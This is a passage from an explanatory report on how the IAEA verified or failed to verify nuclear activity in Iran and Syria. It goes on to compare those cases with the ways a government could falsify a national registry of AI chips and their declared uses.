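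In 2005 Pakistan, the source of Iran's original centrifuge parts, gave the IAEA some components for comparison. The results largely supported Iran's claim that most of the highly enriched uranium particles had come from abroad. The swipe samples helped expose undeclared tests, but they did not show that Iran had made weapon-grade material.

In November 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, reported that Iran had also enriched uranium with lasers, irradiated uranium in the Tehran Research Reactor and separated a little plutonium from it, without declaring these activities. He later reported that Iran had corrected these breaches. In September 2005 the Board nevertheless found Iran in non-compliance, citing its "many failures and breaches" and its history of concealment. The Board reported the matter to the UN Security Council in February 2006, after Iran had resumed centrifuge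 research. Iran then stopped applying its Additional Protocol, which it had signed in 2003 but never ratified.

### Fordow and the date of a decision

On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, France and Britain announced that they had been watching the site, inside a mountain at Fordow near the city of Qom. They suspected that Iran had written only because it knew they had found the plant. In October inspectors found the plant at an advanced stage of construction but with no centrifuges installed, so there was no uranium to detect by sampling.

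Iran said that it did not have to report anything until 180 days before uranium arrived, because it had told the IAEA in March 2007 that it was going back to the old Code 3.1. The IAEA replied that the code was part of an arrangement that could change only by agreement. Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement supports the IAEA, since it allows changes "by agreement between" the two sides and does not mention unilateral ones.

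Iran's argument also depended on having decided to build Fordow after March 2007, and Iran said it made the decision in the second half of that year. But commercial satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. If Iran had decided before March 2007 to build an enrichment plant there, it broke the modified code while still accepting it. The IAEA asked for records of the decision and reported in November 2015 that Iran had not supplied all of them.

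Iran described Fordow as a precaution against military attack on Natanz, a risk that later events confirmed. Western leaders objected that a plant for about 3,000 centrifuges was too small to fuel a power reactor but large enough to supply a weapon. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) write in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* that Fordow began as the al-Ghadir project, part of a secret weapons programme known as the Amad Plan, and that its purpose was to turn low-enriched uranium from Natanz into weapon-grade material. They rely on Iranian documents that Israel obtained in 2018.

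The legal result was modest. In March 2009 the IAEA's legal adviser had said that withholding design information was "inconsistent with" Iran's obligations but hard to call non-compliance in itself. The Board used the same phrase about Fordow that November and made no formal finding.

Once Fordow was under safeguards, inspectors could catch problems there more easily. They later found that Iran was running two linked groups of centrifuges in a way that did not match the design it had submitted. Samples contained particles enriched to 83.7%, well above the 60% that Iran declared. Iran answered questions about the particles and accepted more frequent inspections, and the IAEA regarded both matters as settled in 2023.

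### Four places that Iran did not declare

In December 2015, as part of a wider nuclear deal, the Board closed its consideration of Iran's past weapons work. Early in 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive on that work from a warehouse in Tehran, and that September Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN about another warehouse in the city's Turquzabad district. The IAEA reviewed its information and sent Iran questions in 2019. Inspectors then visited three locations in 2019 and 2020, using complementary access under the Additional Protocol, which Iran was applying again. They found particles of processed uranium at all three (IAEA 2025).

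Albright and colleagues summarise what the IAEA concluded about these places and a fourth, Lavisan-Shian, in its comprehensive report of 31 May 2025.

| Place | What the IAEA believes Iran did there | What inspectors found | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian, Tehran | Machined natural uranium in 2003 for neutron sources, which start the chain reaction in a bomb | Ground that Iran had cleared in 2003–2004, too thoroughly for sampling | No longer outstanding |
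| Varamin | Ran a pilot plant for converting uranium, from 1997 until about 2003 | Uranium particles, in 2020 | Unexplained |
| Marivan | Tested explosives for an implosion bomb in 2003 | Uranium particles, in 2020; Iran later demolished a bunker | No longer outstanding |
| Turquzabad, Tehran | Stored equipment and possibly uranium from the other work, 2009–2018 | Uranium particles, in 2019 | Unexplained |

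In May 2023 the IAEA said that Iran had provided "a possible explanation" for the uranium at Marivan, and it dropped the question as "no longer outstanding." That phrase does not mean that the agency accepted Iran's account. Albright and colleagues report that the agency did not consider the questions about Marivan or Lavisan-Shian resolved.

Iran denied having any undeclared material. It told the IAEA in September 2023 that it had tried everything to trace the particles and that its failure implied "sabotage and malicious acts". In March 2024 it said that the case against it rested on forged documents from Israel. Neither claim is absurd, since an intelligence service could scatter dust at a warehouse and Israel wanted the IAEA to find against Iran. But sabotage does not explain why Iran stripped the sites, and the documents were not the only evidence. Satellite images also showed containers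 moving in and out of Turquzabad from 2010 to 2018.

The IAEA also found proof that Iran had obtained some of the agency's confidential papers, including questions that inspectors planned to ask. Iran may therefore have prepared some of its answers in advance.

Routine accounting also turned up a discrepancy in March 2022, when inspectors measured natural uranium that Iran had dissolved at its conversion plant in Isfahan and found that the amount did not match Iran's declaration. The uranium had come from the AEOI's Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran as solid waste and pieces of metal. In February 2024 Iran submitted corrected figures, which closed the gap but implied that it had understated the laboratory's uranium in 2003 and 2004. That October it withdrew the correction, which reopened the gap.

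Buechler warned that inspectors can check a false waste entry only at disposal, but here the waste still existed nearly twenty years later. The IAEA now believes that the laboratory made about 10 kg of undeclared uranium metal and that some of it went to Lavisan-Shian. This is about a thousandth of the 10 tonnes of natural uranium that the agency considers significant, so the metal matters mainly for what Iran did with it. The IAEA can't tell whether Iran used it up, still has it, or mixed it with declared material.

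Outside readers disagreed about how to respond to the report. Albright and colleagues wanted the Board to send the case to the Security Council at once. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* (2025) also found clear evidence of violations but no evidence of a current secret programme, and argued for a new deal. The two readings are factually compatible, because nearly everything the IAEA described at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan took place before 2004. The missing material and equipment from Turquzabad are the more current problem, since the IAEA does not know where they went in 2018.

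### Following centrifuges and ore under the 2015 deal

Iran had reached the wider deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States in July 2015. It allowed Iran to enrich only at Natanz, with at most 5,060 of its oldest type of centrifuge, and to keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67%. Iran also agreed to resume applying its Additional Protocol and the modified Code 3.1. The restrictions took effect in January 2016.

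Inspectors could also monitor things that ordinary safeguards don't cover. They could track uranium ore concentrate to check whether any had gone to a hidden conversion plant such as the one Iraq built at Al Jesira. They put cameras and electronic seals in the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Instruments in the enrichment plants measured enrichment levels continuously.

Centrifuge parts can be counted in the same way as plutonium. For rotors, the fast-spinning tubes inside the machines, the check is:

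**rotors missing = rotors made − (installed + in store + broken)**

Suppose workshops have made 1,000 rotors. If 900 are in declared plants, 60 are in storage and inspectors have watched Iran destroy the other 40, every rotor is accounted for. If 200 had gone to a secret plant, inspectors would find 200 missing, even if that plant had never used declared uranium. To hide such a plant, a government would also have to build a second rotor workshop.

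The count could not show what Iran had made before the cameras arrived. It also did not lead inspectors to Turquzabad, where Iran stored containers throughout the first years of the deal. None of the new counts covered the old equipment there.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. International reports indicated that Iran kept its commitments until July 2019, when it began to exceed the limits. Iran cited a paragraph of the deal that it said let it stop complying if sanctions returned. The US government later accepted that reading, while Britain, France and Germany rejected it.

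On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, the modified code and the extra monitoring under the nuclear deal. Under a temporary arrangement the cameras kept running, but Iran held the recordings and would hand them over only if the deal was revived. The IAEA could then reconstruct its count, as long as the recordings survived. In June 2021 an attack on a centrifuge-parts workshop at Karaj, which Iran called terrorism, destroyed some of the IAEA's equipment, and Iran kept inspectors out of the workshop for months. In June 2022, after the IAEA Board passed a resolution criticising Iran, Iran had the agency remove all the cameras and instruments installed under the deal.

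The IAEA says that it has lost track of Iran's centrifuges, centrifuge parts, heavy water and ore concentrate, and that its knowledge of them "cannot be restored". If inspectors returned today and found 960 centrifuge rotors, they could not tell whether Iran's workshops had made 1,000 or 1,500. The monitoring had produced evidence that did not depend on Iran's own reports, but Iran could switch it off.

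### The finding of June 2025 and the strikes

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance, for the first time since 2005, for failing since 2019 to give "full and timely cooperation" on undeclared material. In the resolution's preamble (IAEA, 2025), the Board objected to cleaned-up sites and explanations that were not technically credible. As with North Korea in 1993, the Board also found that the IAEA could not verify that there had been no diversion. The Board put off reporting the case to the Security Council, which the Western sponsors called a final opportunity for Iran.

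That day Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and said that design information was available there. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning and the visit never took place. On 22 June the United States struck three nuclear facilities. The IAEA judged that the attacks had affected seven declared facilities containing nuclear material, and by the end of the month it had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety.

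The IAEA does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is. Diplomats suspect it is in the tunnels under the site, according to *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026), which relays a Reuters report. The modified code would have required Iran to describe the plant when it decided to build it. Iran has declared the plant, but inspectors can't confirm whether it holds uranium or has ever run.

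### An account that stops on 13 June 2025

The last figures for Iran's enriched uranium date from the day of the first strikes. The IAEA's report of 4 June, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), gives these figures for uranium in the form of uranium hexafluoride.

| Enrichment | Uranium on 13 June 2025 (kg) |
|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 |
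| Up to 60% | 440.9 |
| Total | 9,040.5 |

Another 834.4 kg was in other forms. The IAEA based the estimate on what Iran had reported up to 12 June, on its own earlier inspections and on how the plants had been running. It had verified all but 8 kg of the most enriched material. Uranium at 60% is close to the roughly 90% that weapons typically use. At the IAEA's benchmark of 25 kg of uranium-235 per bomb, a rough calculation is:

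**440.9 kg × 60% ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235, and 265 ÷ 25 ≈ 10 bombs**

How much of the uranium survived is unknown. Iran's foreign minister said in March 2026 that it was "under the rubble" and that Iran had no plan to recover it. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg of the most enriched material is at a single site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In February, satellite images had shown the agency regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The vehicles may have been there to make repairs, guard the site or remove uranium, but the images don't show which.

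Inspections resumed briefly. In September 2025 the IAEA and Iran agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting every declared facility, and inspectors visited several undamaged ones. But later that month Britain, France and Germany brought back earlier UN sanctions, and on 20 November, after another Board resolution, Iran declared the Cairo agreement void. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, the IAEA stopped nearly all its work there. Since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, in June and September.

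On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Niger voted against, as did Russia and China, which can veto any Security Council action. The IAEA reported on 13 November that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. It could not account for the 440.9 kg or the other 8,599.6 kg of uranium hexafluoride (The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026)).

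The IAEA says Article 68 of Iran's safeguards agreement requires Iran to send it a special report on the bombed plants and their uranium "without delay". Iran replies that the agreement has no provisions for war and that the threat of attack makes normal inspections impossible. Russia and China back Iran, and the three governments told the IAEA Board in November that inspections could fully resume only after hostilities ended and Iran had convincing guarantees against new attacks (Vestnik Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*).

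Iran has some reason to fear what inspectors might learn. Military action has followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months, and a list of where the surviving uranium is would also identify targets. The US State Department has offered $20 million for information about the programme, which led Iran to suggest that inspectors might spy for Washington. But this fear does not explain why Iran has shut inspectors out of the research reactor in Tehran, whose location everyone knows, or why it won't say how much uranium it thinks it still has. In February the IAEA offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design at AEOI headquarters in Tehran instead of at the site, but Iran did not accept. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has since proposed "incremental steps" towards normal inspections and promised Iran that his staff would try to protect its confidential information.

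## Syria: a reactor at al-Kibar that was never declared

Iraq and Iran both did secret nuclear work separate from what they declared, but some of it involved buildings or material that inspectors could check. Syria's secret reactor had no such link to anything Syria had declared.

Syria's comprehensive safeguards agreement has been in force since 18 May 1992, according to the IAEA's list of the country's treaties. The main entry in Syria's accounts was the Miniature Neutron Source Reactor, a small research reactor near Damascus. Syria also had a pilot plant at Homs, supported by the UN Development Programme and the IAEA, that purified phosphoric acid and produced yellowcake as a by-product. Inspectors saw several hundred kilograms of yellowcake there in 2004. Like the yellowcake at Al Qaim in Iraq, it had not been processed far enough to fall under full safeguards.

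Meanwhile Syria was building a much larger reactor near the eastern city of Deir ez-Zor, at a site that the IAEA calls Dair Alzour and outsiders usually call al-Kibar. The IAEA had no design for the building and no material balance area there, so the accounts contained no entry to check.

### Construction, bombing and a late warning

Satellite images show that construction began between April and August 2001 and continued until August 2007. According to information the IAEA later received, North Korea was helping Syria build a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor that was not designed to produce electricity. It resembled the reactor at Yongbyon, with a heat output of about 25 megawatts. Such a reactor runs on natural uranium, so Syria could make plutonium without building an enrichment plant.

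Israel bombed the building on 6 September 2007 but did not publicly acknowledge this until March 2018. Within seven weeks of the bombing, Syria had salvaged some equipment, then demolished and buried what was left of the building. It then put up a new building over the rubble, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank.

The IAEA's first report on the case, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008), says the agency received the allegation in April 2008. On 24 April, American intelligence officials told Congress and the press that they had detailed information showing the building was a reactor. The IAEA did not name its source, but Syria referred to "the American allegation" in its reply.

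| Date | Event | Time since the bombing |
|---|---|---|
| 6 September 2007 | Israel destroys the building | – |
| 24 October 2007 | First commercial satellite image after the strike shows the site largely cleared | 7 weeks |
| April 2008 | The IAEA receives the allegation | More than 7 months |
| 23 June 2008 | Inspectors reach the site | 9½ months |

The IAEA complained that the use of force and the late information had "severely hampered" its work. Commercial satellites had photographed the building for years, and the agency later used those images to measure it. But it was a plain, box-shaped building beside a river, and the IAEA had seen no reason to look closer. Because Syria had not declared the reactor, the agency depended on foreign intelligence to find it, and that intelligence arrived after Israel had bombed the building and Syria had cleared the wreckage.

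An earlier warning would probably have helped, because a graphite core is hard to explain away to inspectors at the site. But Syria could have refused them entry, as North Korea did in 1993, and would have had time to move equipment or load fuel. Once the reactor was running, bombing it would have scattered radioactive material, so a government that had decided to strike had a reason not to wait for the IAEA.

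### The evidence that remained

The IAEA had no sharp commercial images from the days after the strike, so it had to use pictures from member states. Images from two of them showed a large central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield and a pool for used fuel in the damaged building. Another photograph from a member state supported the claim that Syria had added walls and a roof to disguise the building's shape. The agency bought a radar image as a check, and it was consistent with the other pictures but not detailed enough to test everything in them.

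Syria allowed inspectors to visit the bombed site once, in June 2008, and to take environmental samples there. They could enter all the buildings still standing, but Syria gave them no documents. It refused access to three other locations that some member states had linked to the reactor. Satellite images showed landscaping and the removal of large containers at those locations shortly after the IAEA asked to see them. The agency noted that these activities might have been unrelated to the reactor.

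Inspectors also examined the pumps that drew water from the river, and the IAEA judged them adequate for a reactor producing 25 megawatts of heat. Removing that much heat with water that warms by 10°C takes about 600 litres a second. Before the bombing, one pipe carried water to the building and another ran back to the river downstream of the pump house, as a cooling system would require.

The samples contained chemically processed particles of natural uranium. In its next report on Syria, in February 2009, the IAEA said that the particles were of a type not included in Syria's declared inventory. Syria's accounts were of some use here, because laboratories could compare the dust with the known material listed in them.

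The uranium particles did not prove that the building was a reactor. The original allegation was that no nuclear material had yet entered it, and the IAEA could not establish where the uranium had come from. Syria argued that one sample held only three particles and that four others from within 30 metres held none. The laboratories later found more particles. They also found graphite, but the particles were too small to show whether it was pure enough for a reactor. The stainless steel they found was of a kind that also has other uses.

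Another clue came from purchasing records, which showed that Syrian organisations had sought pumping equipment and large quantities of graphite and barite, a heavy mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation. The Syrian Atomic Energy Commission bought the barite between 2002 and 2006. It also dealt with the IAEA on Syria's behalf, so, as in Iraq, inspectors were questioning an institution that may have helped with the hidden project.

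### Syria's explanations

Syria said that the building was a military installation connected with missiles and that it had never cooperated with North Korea on nuclear matters. The IAEA's May 2011 report on Syria compares these and other claims with the evidence.

| Syria's explanation | The IAEA's assessment |
|---|---|
| The building was for missiles | Its layout, materials and openings did not suit missile work, which would not need so much river water |
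| The pumps supplied a civilian water treatment plant 5 km away | They had no connection to the plant until Syria relaid the pipes after the bombing |
| The area had too little electricity for a reactor | The site had buried high-voltage equipment, and all the pumps were running in June 2008 |
| The uranium came from Israel's missiles | The particles' isotopes, chemistry and shape did not match uranium munitions |
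| The barite was for hospital radiotherapy rooms | Shipping papers said it was for filtering acid, and the commission stopped deliveries after the bombing |

The evidence about the pipes is the hardest for Syria to answer, because satellite images showed the layout before the strike and inspectors later saw what had replaced it. The electrical evidence is weaker, since the IAEA called the supply only "possibly sufficient" for a reactor. The contradiction over the barite suggests that somebody gave a false reason for buying it, but it doesn't show the true reason.

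To test the missile explanation, the IAEA asked Israel for information about its munitions. Israel replied only that it could not have been the source of the uranium. The agency did not have to rely on that denial, because uranium munitions normally contain depleted uranium, which has less uranium-235 than natural uranium does. The IAEA judged it unlikely that the particles came from the missiles.

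Syria stopped engaging substantively with the IAEA about the site after the June 2008 visit. It claimed it owed the agency no further information because the site was military and not nuclear. The IAEA answered that comprehensive safeguards agreements do not exempt military sites, and offered to protect sensitive information during a visit. Syria also said inspectors could not examine the debris because the debris had been disposed of, according to a September 2010 IAEA report.

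In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. It explained in a footnote that absolute proof of compliance or breach is not possible and that it must draw reasonable inferences from all available information. Its case relied partly on images from governments with an interest in the outcome. But the pumps, pipes, particles and shipping papers all supported its conclusion, and Syria offered no documents to support another explanation.

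### Grams of uranium at the declared reactor

Inspectors learned much more at the small reactor near Damascus. In 2008 and 2009 they found uranium particles there that did not match Syria's reported inventory. Syria first blamed laboratory reference materials or a transport container, but further samples did not support either explanation. In November 2009 Syria admitted to unreported experiments that had turned yellowcake from Homs into tens of grams of uranyl nitrate, a uranium compound.

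Inspectors found another small undeclared quantity of nuclear material during a stock check in March 2010. Syria amended its accounts and, in April 2011, let inspectors take samples at Homs. The results were "not inconsistent" with its latest explanation, and the IAEA returned the matter to routine inspection.

The agency could pursue a few grams for three years because it had a reactor to revisit, a list to compare with the dust, and an official who had to explain any difference. It had none of these at al-Kibar after its June 2008 visit.

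### The Board's finding

On 9 June 2011 the Board of Governors found Syria in non-compliance for building the reactor without declaring it or providing its design. The Board thus treated construction itself as something Syria had to report, though no one had shown that the reactor ever held uranium. The Board had made no formal finding when Iran built Fordow without reporting it.

In a resolution, the Board called on Syria to correct its reports and give inspectors access to information, places, material and people. It also reported the case to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The Board adopted the resolution by a vote, according to the IAEA's September 2025 report on Syria, whereas in 1993 it had called for access to North Korea's waste sites without a vote.

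The Security Council took no action against Syria over the reactor as the country slid into civil war. For 13 years, the IAEA could not say what the three other locations were.

### The special inspection that the IAEA never requested

Syria had no Additional Protocol in force, so inspectors could not request complementary access. At the three locations they could demand only a special inspection, which the IAEA may request when a state's information is inadequate. The IAEA never requested one. In November 2008 it asked to visit further places "as a transparency measure", which Syria was free to refuse.

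Critics argue that the legal test for a special inspection was plainly met. By early 2009 the IAEA had found uranium that didn't match anything Syria had declared, and Syria had left many of its questions unanswered. The agency later wrote that Syria's statements were "limited in detail" and "not supported by documentation". If Syria had refused a formal request, the Board would have had a clear breach to act on two years earlier. The delay also gave Syria more time to clean up the three locations. Some critics also worried that states would stop expecting the agency to use this power, because it had not used it against an unwilling government since North Korea's refusal.

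Defenders reply that Syria would almost certainly have refused, and that the IAEA could not have forced its way in. North Korea had answered the same demand by announcing its withdrawal from the treaty. The Board was also divided and might not have backed the request. The list of places came from foreign intelligence, and in 2008 some governments had only just allowed the IAEA to show Syria the satellite images they had supplied. A confrontation could also have ended Syria's cooperation over the research reactor.

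Yukiya Amano, who became director general in December 2009, said in June 2011 that Syria had had "ample time" to cooperate. "Nevertheless, we had obtained enough information to draw a conclusion," he added, according to Nuclear Engineering International. This is a reasonable defence for the destroyed building, but it doesn't cover the three other locations, for which the IAEA said that year it could provide no assessment.

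The critics have the better argument about those locations. The IAEA had little to lose by making a formal request in 2009, when Syria had already stopped cooperating on the site. It is less clear that a request would have worked. If Syria had refused, the Board would have had firmer legal ground but might still not have obtained an inspection.

### Sampling and excavation since 2024

In March 2024 the IAEA agreed with President Bashar al-Assad's government to reopen the unresolved questions. Inspectors took samples at two of the three locations that June and at the third in October, before rebels overthrew Assad in December.

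The samples from one location contained many particles of processed natural uranium. Grossi told the Board in September 2025 that some were consistent with turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide, according to Arms Control Today (2025). This is an early step in making metal fuel for a reactor like Yongbyon's. The new government said it had no information to explain the particles. In April 2025 it had accepted the IAEA's request to return to the location. On 4 June Grossi met President Ahmed al-Sharaa in Damascus, and Syria agreed to cooperate with full transparency on its past nuclear work. Inspectors took more samples at the location the next day.

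On 17 July 2026 Syria told the IAEA in a letter that it had found nuclear material at another undeclared place. Grossi went there in August (Davenport 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). He later said that inspectors had to break down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material, and that they found boxes scattered everywhere, according to *Regimul Assad construia în Siria un reactor nuclear* by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3.

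They confirmed about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods. Syria's accounts had left out more than seven times the 10 tonnes that the agency considers significant. A reactor like the one at Yongbyon holds about 50 tonnes of fuel, so Syria had enough rods for a full load with some to spare. If Syria had used the fuel as North Korea apparently used its own before 1990, a rough estimate is:

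**55 tonnes × about 0.285 kg per tonne ≈ 16 kg of plutonium**

That amount of plutonium is about two significant quantities, before losses in separation. The 25-megawatt reactor would have needed nearly two years at full power to produce it.

Excavators at al-Kibar had meanwhile uncovered cooling equipment that the IAEA called "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor", according to Al-Monitor (2026). The agency reported to its members on 1 September that Syria's former authorities had failed to declare a reactor under construction, a plant that made fuel for it, and a store for fuel and uranium scrap. Grossi called the design "very efficient" at making material for weapons, Liechtenstein (2026) reported in *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*. He also said that nobody could judge the former government's intentions.

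On 9 September, without a dissenting vote, the Board ended the 2011 finding of non-compliance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past* (2026). Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia had proposed the resolution, which asks Grossi to keep reporting on the excavation. The uranium will stay in Syria under IAEA cameras.

Syria maintains that it reported the uranium on its own initiative, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the United States brokered a secret deal over a nuclear site that Israel had been watching for two years. Both accounts could be true, since a new government with no stake in the old lie might volunteer what it knew others had already found. An American official told Axios that the material at the site included yellowcake, but the IAEA said the material it verified was metal.

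The IAEA can now verify the 73 tonnes as it would any declared stock. To judge whether that is everything, inspectors would have to compare it with the amount of ore concentrate that went into the fuel plant, using records from the plant or its suppliers. The Board has not asked Grossi to investigate North Korea's part in the project, Al-Monitor reported. The Algemeiner opinion article *Turning a Page on Syria’s Proliferation Past* objects that this leaves open whether North Korea also helped Syria prepare to separate plutonium. In August, Grossi's team visited a place that Syria had intended for plutonium separation.

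## How a government could falsify a national registry of AI chips

Syria kept a reactor, a fuel plant and 73 tonnes of uranium out of its nuclear accounts, and the accounts still added up. A government could leave AI chips out of a national registry in the same way, and it could also lie about how the listed chips were being used. AI chips, such as those from the American company Nvidia, are processors that perform huge numbers of calculations in parallel, as training and running AI models requires.

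### What a registry would hold

So far, designs for AI chip registries exist mostly in research papers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that allied countries give every state-of-the-art chip a unique identifier and track it from the factory to the data centre to its destruction. Under *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), chip factories and their suppliers would report their production and sales to an international body, and inspectors would compare the registry entries with factory logs, customs papers and purchase records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens a chip registry to nuclear material accountancy and describes such a registry as feasible in the near term.

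| Entry | What it would record | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Model, number and identifiers | Physical inventory |
| Owners and sales | Who holds the chips, and every purchase, import, sale and scrapping | Inventory change reports |
| Sites | Where each data centre is and how large | Design information on a plant |
| Workloads, in some proposals | What the chips train or run | A reactor's operating records |

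Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe owners registering their chips and where they are kept with a central regulator, and updating the entry when they sell. Under an international agreement, that regulator could report to other governments or to an international agency, much as a national system reports a country's uranium to the IAEA.

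Workloads are the most sensitive entry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, points out that a full declaration of use would include trained models and algorithms, which rivals would like to steal. A list of chips and sites is less useful to a competitor. The paper suggests that companies submit usage data through technology that lets a verifier run agreed tests without seeing the data.

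The United States and Malaysia have taken steps towards such reporting, mainly to keep chips from reaching China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Exporters don't need a licence if the recipient has an American parent company, but they must then report to the Bureau monthly, according to a law firm's summary, Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia has controlled the export and transit of American AI chips since July 2025. It also expects to introduce a bill in 2027 that would make data centres disclose how many chips subject to US export controls they import, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US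 chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Neither country's rules amount to an inventory of all its AI chips. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December that "we do not even know who is importing these chips" and asked Washington for a list of buyers, The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports. In early December the US Congress was also considering bills to require location trackers on some chips, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach one of them, the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill, which had yet to pass.

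### Declared and undeclared use

Baker and colleagues adapted an IAEA framework to AI. They ask whether a country's declared uses of AI computing match its descriptions and follow the rules, and whether it has undeclared uses or data centres. These are close to the IAEA's questions about correctness and completeness.

A government could cheat in four ways. It could misreport what its chips did, or report truthfully and hope nobody notices that the work broke the rules. It could also run undeclared work on chips that inspectors know about, much as Iraq irradiated undeclared material in a reactor the IAEA visited, or use chips that inspectors do not know about. A registry of chips and sites mainly addresses the last method. For listed chips, it gives inspectors a total to account for but does not show what the chips computed.

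Baker and colleagues argue that a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest part, because a rational cheater will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. Suppose inspectors would catch a false workload 90% of the time, unreported work in a known data centre 70% of the time, and a hidden data centre 10% of the time. A government that wants to escape detection would build the hidden data centre, and even perfect checks on workloads would not raise its 10% chance of being caught.

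Iraq mostly fits this account, since it enriched uranium at Tarmiya, where the IAEA wasn't looking. But its crash programme of August 1990 relied on the safeguarded fuel because its leaders were in a hurry. Baker and colleagues allow for this, noting that high costs on one route may push a cheater to take more risk on another.

They also admit that the rule does not account for a government that cheats a little in several places, keeping each violation too small to attract attention. To fix this, they propose setting the limit for each part well below the amount that matters overall, for example at half that amount.

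### The kinds of false entry

A government can leave a data centre and all its chips out of the registry, much as Syria failed to declare its reactor at al-Kibar and Iraq its nuclear site at Tarmiya. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training of AI models as the two violations that verification must detect. Satellites may spot a large site, but a government could spread its chips among small ones, which Syria could not have done with its reactor. Scher and Thiergart warn that, as methods improve, several groups of around 5,000 chips might carry out a large training run together.

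A government could also list a data centre but understate what is in it. North Korea understated its reprocessing this way, and Iran understated the uranium at a laboratory in Tehran. An owner could record working chips as scrapped, much like the false waste entry in the fuel-factory example. A regulator could make this harder than it is with nuclear waste by requiring owners to hand over the dead chips.

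A registry could list the right number of chips and still understate their computing power. Registries and agreements may use H100-equivalents, which express a stock of mixed chips as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. Nvidia's newer B200 has more than twice the computing power of an H100, so a company that recorded 10,000 B200s as H100s would understate its total by at least 10,000 H100-equivalents.

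Electricity figures would not settle such a question. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that the H100 is rated at 700 watts and the B200 at 1,000, and that neither necessarily draws its rated power in use. Even if they did, chips drawing 70 megawatts could be 100,000 H100s or 70,000 B200s, and the B200s would count as more than 140,000 H100-equivalents. An inspector reading the meter would also have to subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment.

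A government could declare every chip truthfully but lie about what the chips are used for. For example, a company might report that it used a group of chips to answer customers' questions when it had used them to train a new model. The closest nuclear parallel is Iraq's misuse of its declared reactor. Scher and Thiergart think verifiers would struggle to distinguish different kinds of work using outside measurements, such as power use, if a well-resourced state were trying to deceive them. Temporary access to the code would make it easier to tell them apart.

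An agreement might allow governments to leave military computing out of the registry. A government could then move a forbidden project into an exempt data centre, and the registry would remain accurate. Without an exemption, a government can still cite secrecy, as Syria did over al-Kibar. Honest governments may also be reluctant to declare their data centres, since an adversary could use the list to choose targets. Baker and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

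Where private companies own the chips, a government that wants a false registry also has to tell them what to report. In Iraq and Iran, the people who received such orders were state employees. A cloud company may have foreign investors, customers and staff, any of whom might reveal the order. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes among their six proposed layers of verification. But a company that needs the government's permits and electricity would find an order hard to refuse.

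### Deceived governments

A registry can also be wrong because companies have lied to the government. In 2025 Singapore charged three men over a US$390 million fraud involving servers that were supposed to go to Malaysia. Malaysia's trade minister at the time said investigators had found no evidence that the chips reached the data centre named as their destination, according to Malay Mail's *Malaysia to boost export controls following US scrutiny* (2025). His successor said in November 2026 that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips legally and then shipped them abroad. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Singapore and Malaysia were still investigating whether companies had sent servers onward contrary to their declarations.

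Even an honest company may not know enough to report accurately. An analyst quoted by The Jakarta Post said that operators who rent out space and power often have little idea who ultimately uses the computing.

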